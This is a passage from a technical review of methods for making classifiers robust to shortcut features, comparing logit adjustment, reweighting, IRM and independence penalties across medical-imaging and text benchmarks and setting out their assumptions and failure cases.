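| ERM | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Balancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and balancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
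| MMD | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

On the X-rays, balancing raised the AUC after the reversal from 0.46 to 0.84. Distance correlation alone hardly helped. This fits the earlier argument about unweighted penalties, since two parts that predict correlated labels well cannot be independent. However, the mutual information penalty did well without balancing, which the argument does not explain. It took 52 minutes to converge on the X-rays, compared with 3 for distance correlation with balancing.

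Adding distance correlation to balancing improved the AUC by 0.08 on the eye scans but by only 0.01 on the other two tasks. The evidence for combining the two methods therefore comes mainly from one dataset with an artificial shortcut, where the results for balancing alone varied by 0.09 between runs.

The poor results for MMD are weak evidence about the MMD penalties described earlier, because those penalties apply MMD differently. Veitch and colleagues and Makar and colleagues compare a network's outputs or features across values of the shortcut. Müller and Berens compare the distributions of the representation's two parts, which does not measure whether the parts depend on each other. If both parts were identical copies of the shortcut, their distributions would match and the penalty would be near zero.

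### Shrinking coefficients does not identify the shortcut

A simpler approach is to penalise large coefficients and hope that the shortcut's coefficient shrinks most. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) tested this in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, using linear models. Some inputs were known causes of the label, and the rest were a mixture of unrecognised causes and shortcuts. They compared L1 regularisation (which penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values), L2 (the sum of their squares), EYE (a mixture of L1 and L2) and the causal effect regularisation of Kumar and colleagues. L1 and L2 left the known causes unpenalised.

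All four methods worked when the shortcut was correlated only with known causes, because the model could get the same information from those causes without penalty. When the shortcut was correlated with the unrecognised causes, L1, L2 and EYE failed, and L1 made matters worse.

Suppose the label is the sum of two unrecognised causes, and in training the shortcut equals that sum. L1 selects the shortcut because using it requires one coefficient of 1, for a penalty of 1, while using the two causes requires two such coefficients, for a penalty of 2. L2 spreads the weight, giving the shortcut a coefficient of 2/3 and each cause 1/3.

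Causal effect regularisation succeeded because it penalises each feature in inverse proportion to its estimated effect on the label. In these simulations, Hong and colleagues set the shortcut's effect to 0.001 and every other feature's to 1, so the shortcut's penalty was 1,000 times that of any other feature. This result shows that the method works if someone already knows which feature is the shortcut. On real sentence pairs, penalties strong enough to reduce reliance on negation words also made the predictions worse. In a small neural network, the methods failed even when the shortcut was correlated only with known causes.

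### Why the rankings change

Benchmarks mix shortcut learning with other problems, such as class imbalance. When Yang and colleagues withheld all shortcut labels on CheXpert, group DRO still raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.7%. Without those labels, group DRO treats each class as a group, so the gain came from balancing the classes. Correcting the softmax for class frequencies, the simplest form of logit adjustment, reached 73.8%. On Waterbirds, the same correction raised worst-group accuracy only from 69.1% to 74.1%.

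They also tested balancing in different parts of the network. Balancing only the final classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets where the main problem was spurious correlation and by 11.9 points where it was class imbalance. It did not help where some attributes were merely rare, and it slightly lowered accuracy where the test data contained attributes absent from training. Retraining the last layer can therefore look excellent or useless depending on which datasets a benchmark includes.

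Ravuru and Srivastava found such a reversal using groups their programs had identified in text. One of their methods, product of experts, trains a small model on the shortcut patterns alone and combines its predictions with the main network's during training. This is close to putting ln P(y | s) in the loss, with the small model's estimate in place of counted frequencies. The first column below gives BERT's accuracy on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which word overlap is often misleading. The second gives its worst-group accuracy in detecting toxic comments.

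| Method | HANS | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.4% | 59.0% |
| Product of experts | 63.8% | 66.0% |
| Product of experts with example weights | 65.0% | 64.7% |
| Retraining the last layer | no better than ERM | 71.8% |

The sentence task seems to depend on patterns of syntax that retraining only the last layer cannot reweight. The improvement over ERM also depended on the network. With RoBERTa, ERM already reached 74.5% on HANS, and the best method added only 4.1 points, compared with 12.6 for BERT.

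The strength of the shortcut also affects how the methods rank. On the digits, Müller and Berens found almost no benefit from any method when the shortcut matched the label in up to 85% of training examples. At 98%, the best methods improved the AUC by 0.25 to 0.30, while distance correlation and MMD without balancing improved it by about 0.10. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%.

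Methods with similar average accuracy can differ on individual tests. In *Spawrious* (2023), an image benchmark with six tests, IRM averaged 71.9% accuracy and group DRO 72.6%, but group DRO was ahead by five points on one test and IRM by nearly seven on another.

### Testing many strengths of confounding

A single reversed test set measures performance at only one correlation between the shortcut and the label. Sheng, Tan and colleagues (*When Prompts Interact*, 2026) measured performance across a range of correlations on five text datasets. They left GPT-2 unchanged and trained a soft prompt, a sequence of 100 vectors placed before the text. After training a prompt to predict the label, they used a linear approximation around it to find the change that would make it predict the shortcut. They then shifted the prompt along that direction to counteract the shortcut, choosing the amount using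 validation data with the same correlation as the training data.

Each classifier's score is the area under its precision-recall curve, which is about 0.5 for guessing when the labels are balanced. In the toxic-comment training data, positive labels were five times as common for one shortcut value as for the other. When the test data reversed this correlation, the full method scored 0.788, while a simpler version, which trained both prompts from the same starting point without the linear approximation, scored 0.534. Averaged over all the test correlations, the full method scored 0.847 and the simpler version 0.748.

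The method's score also depended on the direction of the training correlation. For drug abuse in clinical notes, it scored 0.919 after a reversal in one direction and 0.654 in the other. Its advantage over the simpler version disappeared in Qwen3-8B, the largest model tested, where both averaged about 0.91 on two datasets.

The method beat IRM, group DRO and last-layer retraining on nearly all of the five datasets. But the comparison omitted the two simple balancing methods that had performed best in the *DeconDTN-Toolkit* benchmark.

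If P(x | y, s) is stable and the label frequencies stay the same, a classifier's accuracy is a weighted average of fixed group accuracies, and only the weights change with the shortcut's strength. In the small example, accuracy is a straight line in q, the rate at which S agrees with Y. Testing accuracy at many strengths therefore adds little if the accuracy of every group is reported, because accuracy at any strength can be calculated from those values. The area under the precision-recall curve is not a weighted average of fixed group values, so it has to be measured at each strength.

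### What each score hides

Here are four predictors for the small example, with two kinds of accuracy and the AUC after S's agreement falls from 90% to 10%. The last predictor ranks patients by C but estimates everyone's chance of disease at below 50%, so it never predicts 1.

| Predictor | Reversed accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Reversed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10% | 0% | 0.15 |
| C alone | 75% | 75% | 0.75 |
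| Opposite of S | 90% | 0% | 0.90 |
| C alone, probabilities too low | 50% | 0% | 0.75 |

A predictor that follows the opposite of S gets a high reversed accuracy, even though it depends entirely on the shortcut. A method that overcorrects can therefore look better than one that ignores S. A balanced test set would reveal the problem, because this predictor would be right on only half of the examples.

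A method that scores near chance can still rank first on reversed data if the others score below chance. In predicting death in hospital, a fully linear version of the prompt method scored 0.511 after one reversal, while Sheng and colleagues' main method scored 0.443. The linear version's performance was also the steadiest across correlations, but only because it had learned so little. It averaged 0.526, compared with 0.567 for the main method.

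The AUC depends only on how a classifier ranks cases, so it does not show that the last predictor in the table misses every sick patient. It also does not show how much shortcut information remains in the network. On the X-rays, balancing gave nearly the same AUC with and without the distance-correlation penalty, but a simple classifier could correctly predict the patient's sex from the disease part of the representation 67% of the time after balancing alone, compared with 54% with the penalty. The network does not necessarily use this information. On two of their datasets, Sheng and colleagues found settings where the shortcut had less influence on the predictions but remained easy to detect in the network's representation.

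The right predictor in the table has the highest worst-group accuracy, but the other three all have the same score. Worst-group accuracy also doesn't measure how often a positive prediction is correct. Suppose only 10% of patients have the disease. The ERM predictor then predicts disease only when C and S both indicate it, and 75% of its positive predictions are right. Its worst-group accuracy is 0%, because it misses every sick patient without the shortcut. The predictor that follows C has a worst-group accuracy of 75%, but only 25% of its positive predictions are right. Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off on real data, where models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision.

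"Worst-group accuracy" can also refer to different measurements. If each group is a combination of label and shortcut, changing how common the groups are should not change the accuracy within any of them. But worst-group accuracy in the *DeconDTN-Toolkit* experiments changed almost linearly with the strength of the correlation, so the groups there were probably whole sources. In the small example, ERM's lowest accuracy across values of S falls from 90% to 10% after the reversal, while its lowest accuracy across combinations of S and Y is 0% both before and after.

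### Logit adjustment against IRM

None of these benchmarks compares IRM with logit adjustment for the frequencies of label and shortcut combinations. Yang and colleagues included IRM and a form of logit adjustment that corrects only for class frequencies. Sun and colleagues tested adjustment for the combinations against ERM, group DRO and training on groups of equal size, but not against IRM.

A direct test would need data with both shortcut labels and recorded environments, and it should vary how much the environments differ. IRMv1 needs a much heavier penalty when they differ little, but the size of this difference would not affect logit adjustment, which uses only the pooled frequencies.

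## Which assumptions does each method need, and what happens when one fails?

Each method needs information beyond the inputs and labels, and requires part of the process that produced the data to stay the same. In the last column of the table, "any P(S | Y)" means that the link between shortcut and label can change freely while everything else stays as it was in training.

| Method | Labels or environments needed | Causal structure assumed | What must stay stable | Overlap needed | Shifts covered |
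|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit adjustment | S for each training example | Anti-causal | P(x \| y, s) | Yes | Any P(S \| Y) |
| Reweighting | S for each training example | Anti-causal | P(x \| y, s) | Yes | Any P(S \| Y) |
| Weighted MMD penalty | S, with few values | Anti-causal, and the input determines C | P(C \| Y), P(x \| C, s), P(Y) | Yes | Any P(S \| Y) |
| NuRD | S, which can be as complex as an image border | Anti-causal | P(x \| y, s), P(Y) | Yes | Any P(S \| Y) |
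| Conditional penalty | S, with few values | Anti-causal, or causal with selection only and a purely spurious link | Causal mechanisms, P(Y) | Yes | A new mix of the common cause, or a new selection rule |
| Marginal penalty | S, with few values | Causal with confounding only | Causal mechanisms, P(Y) | For the worst-case guarantee | A new mix of the common cause |
| IRM | Environments | Input contains causes of the label, or anti-causal with equal label frequencies | P(Y \| C) | No | Any that leave P(Y \| C) unchanged |
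| Proxy-based logit adjustment | A biased network that relies on S and not on C | Anti-causal | P(x \| y, s) | Yes | Any P(S \| Y) |
| Test-time editing | A known shortcut and an accurate editor | Anti-causal with a purely spurious link | P(C \| Y), P(x \| C, s), P(Y) | Yes, with equal weights | Any P(S \| Y) |

Logit adjustment and reweighting perform equally well across all these shifts only if the link is purely spurious. Otherwise, a feature that mixes S and Y can still distort their predictions. Puli and colleagues note that NuRD doesn't need P(Y) to stay fixed if the analyst knows the new label frequencies.

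The cases below break one assumption at a time in the small example.

### No exceptions to the shortcut

Suppose S agrees with Y in every training example, so two of the four groups are empty. The logit correction for S=1 is then the logarithm of 50% divided by zero, which is undefined, as are the weights for the empty groups. The two remaining groups get equal weights, so weighted training is the same as ERM and the classifier follows S.

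Adding imaginary examples to avoid dividing by zero does not help, because the correction then depends on how many the analyst adds. In a dataset of 10,000, one extra example per group gives a correction of 8.5, and ten give 6.2.

The conditional penalty can't be computed here, because it compares examples with S=0 and S=1 within each label, and each label has only one value of S. The marginal penalty can still be computed, but S and Y are identical, so a prediction that is independent of S is also independent of the label and therefore useless.

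IRM can still work if S is sometimes wrong in another environment. If S is always right at one hospital and right 80% of the time at another, IRM rejects it as unstable and keeps C. But the cases where S is wrong also restore overlap in the pooled data, where S is right 90% of the time, so an analyst who has recorded S can use logit adjustment as well.

Test-time editing can sometimes work even when S always equals Y in the training data. A model trained on such data predicts 100% for every version of an input with S=1 and 0% for every version with S=0. Averaging these predictions with equal weights gives every patient a 50% chance. The best weights, P(s | C), give a patient with C=1 a 75% chance, which is correct because 75% of training cases with C=1 have S=1. Matton and colleagues assume overlap in their theory, but this calculation only needs every combination of C and S to occur in the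 data, which they do here because C is sometimes wrong. The method also needs an editor that can change S without changing C, and the data do not provide that separation.

### Environments that do not differ

If S is right 90% of the time at both hospitals, the ERM predictor gives the correct probabilities at both. It satisfies IRM's constraint and has the lowest loss, so IRM selects it. Its accuracy falls to 10% if S reverses. Grunenwald and colleagues describe this case as IRM degenerating to ERM. Logit adjustment still recovers C.

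Puli and colleagues warn against splitting the data by S and treating the two halves as environments, which an analyst with shortcut labels but no environments might consider. With this split, IRM's constraint would favour keeping the shortcut, as in the *DeconDTN-Toolkit* benchmark, where the environments were the shortcut values. In the small example, the predictor that uses C alone violates the constraint, because P(Y=1 | C=1) is 96.4% in one half and 25% in the other.

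### Wrong shortcut labels

Programs often produce shortcut labels, and they make mistakes, as with the chest drains that Pedersen and colleagues found by eye. Suppose 10% of the recorded values of S are wrong at random. Among patients with Y=1, the share recorded as S=1 is then

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

The correction shrinks from ln(90/10) = 2.20 to ln(82/18) = 1.52. For a patient with C=0 and S=1, subtracting the smaller correction after training leaves a predicted 40% chance of disease instead of the correct 25%. The prediction still agrees with C if this patient's S is recorded correctly. If S is recorded incorrectly, the correction has the wrong sign and raises the predicted odds of disease from 3 to 1 to about 14 to 1.

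The errors do more damage when the labels enter training. If the correction is in the loss, one in ten training examples pushes the network in the wrong direction, and the same patient gets a probability of about 49%. Reweighting gives almost the same result. Once the error rate passes about 10.5%, both methods produce a classifier that follows S whenever C and S disagree.

Someone who estimates the error rate by checking a sample by hand can repair the post-training correction. If the error rate is 10%, the true share of sick patients with S=1 is (0.82 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 90%, which gives 2.20 again.

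Errors that depend on the label can also make the correction too large. If a program finds every drain in sick patients but misses half of those in healthy patients, it records drains in 90% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones. The correction becomes ln 18, or 2.89, and a patient with C=1 and a drain gets a 60% chance of disease instead of 75%.

### A second shortcut that nobody recorded

A method that uses labels for S does not remove an independent shortcut, such as the feature B that logit correction and EIIL left in place in an earlier example. The conditional penalty does not detect B either, because predictions based on B are independent of S given Y.

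IRM removes B only if B's reliability varies between hospitals. It discards B if B is right 85% of the time at one hospital and 75% at the other, but keeps B if it is right 80% of the time at both. Even when two shortcuts each vary in reliability, IRM may keep a combination of them that is stable, like the sum of the two scanner marks described earlier.

Recording the source of a shortcut is therefore more useful than recording one of its traces. Suppose a metal token and a scanner pattern both come from the hospital and are otherwise unrelated to the diagnosis. Once the hospital is known, neither adds information about Y, so correcting for the hospital removes both. Correcting for the token removes the scanner pattern only as far as the token identifies the hospital. If the token identifies it 90% of the time, the correction is 1.52 instead of 2.20, as with the wrong labels.

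### An input that causes the label

Logit adjustment assumes that P(x | y, s) is stable, which is hard to justify if the input causes the label. Suppose an input feature C causes the label Y, and Y matches C 75% of the time wherever the classifier is used. If C=1 in 50% of training cases but 80% of cases at a new site, the share of positive cases with C=1 rises from 75% to 92%, so P(x | y, s) has changed.

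The corrected predictor is still correct after this change, because P(Y=1 | C=1) is still 75%. It becomes wrong if the analyst also updates it for the new label frequencies. At the new site 65% of cases are positive, so the usual update for label shift raises the 75% to 85%. The 85% would be right if the data were anti-causal with the same label frequencies. Whether to update for a change in label frequencies therefore depends on the direction of the arrow between C and Y.

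When there is confounding, logit adjustment can fail to remove the shortcut. In the earlier product-review example, where sentiment is the shortcut, a review that mentions a rival product has a predicted 79% chance of a helpful vote if it is positive and 70% if it is negative, even after the correction for equally common groups. Sentiment still changes the prediction, although the dataset has overlap and every shortcut label is correct.

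### Matching the method to the causal structure

Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, work out which invariance condition suits which causal structure when the analyst has environments but no shortcut labels. They define a kind of shift in which an unobserved factor S affects the input but not the label, and a common cause links S to the label. Environments differ only in the distribution of this common cause. They prove that the causal graph must then belong to one of three families, and each family implies a different condition on an invariant representation:

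- Anti-causal. The label and S both affect the input. In photographs used to screen for diabetic eye damage, for example, the disease affects the retina and the room lighting affects the picture. The representation must be independent of the environment given Y.
- Confounded outcome. The input causes the label, and the common cause also affects the label directly, as in the product reviews. The representation must be independent of the environment.
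- Confounded descendant. The input contains both causes and effects of the label, as a set of medical tests might. The invariant part consists of the causes, and Y must be independent of the environment given the representation.

The first two conditions are the ones Veitch and colleagues derived for shortcut labels, with the environment in place of S. IRM is meant to enforce the third, so it suits the confounded-descendant structure. In anti-causal data, IRM generally fails when label frequencies differ across environments, for the reason given earlier, unless the analyst first reweights the environments to make those frequencies equal.

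Wang and Veitch tested this with two features, much like C and S in the small example. The content matched the label 75% of the time in all four training environments, and the shortcut matched it between 80% and 95% of the time. The share of positive labels ranged from 10% to 90%. In the test, the labels were balanced and the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

In the anti-causal version, IRMv1 kept the shortcut. It predicted a positive label only when both features indicated one, which implies a test accuracy of 42.5%. With balanced labels, its scores depended only on the content and were about ±1.1, almost exactly the ideal ±ln 3. This gives an accuracy of 75%.

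They then changed the data so that the content caused the label and the label frequencies differed because the content did. The reliabilities stayed the same, but the results reversed. Plain IRMv1 now found the content, while IRMv1 with balanced labels gave every input a score of zero.

Balancing fails there because it disturbs a stable relationship. At the site where C=1 in 80% of cases, giving both labels equal weight lowers P(Y=1 | C=1) from 75% to 62%, so C looks unstable when that site is compared with one where C=1 in half of all cases. Wang and Veitch point out that people who use IRM often balance the labels routinely without reporting it, although this amounts to changing the assumed causal structure.

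The causal structure also determines how useful an invariant representation is. In the confounded-descendant case, the best predictor built on it is also the best in every environment. In the anti-causal case, only changes in the label frequencies can hurt the predictor, and small changes do little harm. In the confounded-outcome case, there is no guarantee without a further assumption, such as the additive one described earlier.

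Training on edited copies of the data is the exception. Wang and Veitch prove that a model trained to treat all copies alike becomes the best invariant predictor under any of the three structures, provided the edits cover every value of S and change nothing else. Real edits rarely meet both conditions. For instance, changing a bird's colour may turn it into another species.

The theory covers links created by a common cause but not those created by selection. Wang and Veitch also say it is an open question how often real changes between environments take the form they describe.

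### What the data can show

Overlap is the easiest assumption to check, because the analyst can count the examples in each group. A combination may still be possible even if its group is empty. If none of 1,000 sick patients lacks a drain, the true share without one could still be as high as 0.3%. When S is something like an image border, there are no groups to count. The warning sign is then a model that predicts Y from S with probabilities close to 0 or 1, which leads to very large weights.

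Zhou and colleagues check whether environments differ enough for IRM by measuring how much each feature's correlation with the label varies between them. In the earlier two-hospital example, S's correlation with the label is 0.8 at one hospital and 0.6 at the other, a range of 0.2. C's correlation is 0.5 at both, so its range is zero.

They summarise these ranges by their median. For features taken from ERM networks, the median was 0.22 in the low-diversity version of Waterbirds and 0.42 in the high-diversity version. On coloured digits it was 0.12 even when the environments were designed not to differ, so a value above zero is not evidence of useful variation. The median can also be low when there is a single unstable shortcut among many stable features, so the individual ranges are more informative. But label frequencies also affect those ranges. If 80% of patients at the second hospital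 had the disease, C's correlation there would be 0.42, even though C is as reliable as before.

With several environments, such as hospitals, the analyst can also test whether P(x | y, s) has been stable across them. The test is to train a classifier, within each group of examples that share y and s, to predict which hospital an example came from. If a good classifier does no better than chance, the assumption is plausible for those hospitals. If it does better than chance, the hospitals differ in something besides the label and the recorded shortcut, which could be a harmless change in brightness, an unrecorded shortcut or a change in the content.

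We can compare how the label relates to the input in two environments only for inputs that occur in both. Patel notes that if an environment has no examples of an input, its data don't constrain how the label relates to that input there. If one hospital treats only children and another only adults, we can't tell from their data whether a pattern on an X-ray means the same thing at both.

Measuring the dependence between predictions and S on held-out data shows whether a penalty's condition holds, but not whether that condition was the right one for the graph or whether the classifier would give the same answer if S changed.

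### What requires knowledge of how the data arose

Someone has to decide which feature is the shortcut, as the first section explained. Ravuru and Srivastava, for instance, count an attribute as spuriously correlated if knowing its value changes the probability of a label. In the small example, both C and S meet this definition.

The direction of causation is almost as difficult to determine. The data can help if the analyst already knows one content feature, C, and has environments with different label frequencies. If P(C | Y) is stable across these environments, that suggests the data are anti-causal (Y causes C), while a stable P(Y | C) suggests that C causes Y. If the label frequencies are equal, both can be stable, and stability then can't distinguish the two structures.

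The analyst also has to judge whether C and S share an unrecorded cause. The guarantees apply only if the place where the classifier will be used belongs to the shift family, and data from other places cannot establish that.

### Choosing a method

1. Find out from the people who collected the data why S predicts the label. Keep S if it causes the label, or if the link will remain reliable where the classifier is used.
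2. Count the examples in each group. If a group is empty, collect some exceptions to the shortcut before trying to correct for it.
3. If accurate edits are possible, train on edited copies, or average predictions over edits if the model cannot be retrained. Check a sample of the edits by hand.
4. If the dataset records S and is anti-causal, use logit adjustment or reweighting, after checking how many of the shortcut labels are wrong. Add the weighted MMD penalty if exceptions are scarce, and consider NuRD if S has too many values to count. If the input causes the label and the link comes from confounding, use the marginal penalty without weights.
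5. If the dataset records only environments, check that the suspected shortcut varies between them. Use IRM if the input contains causes of the label. For anti-causal data, balance the labels within each environment first, or compare the environments within each label.
6. If the dataset records neither, label S by hand in a small sample and see whether the ERM network follows S when S and the content disagree. Use its predictions as a proxy only if it does.
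7. Measure accuracy separately in every group on held-out data, including the groups where S is wrong.
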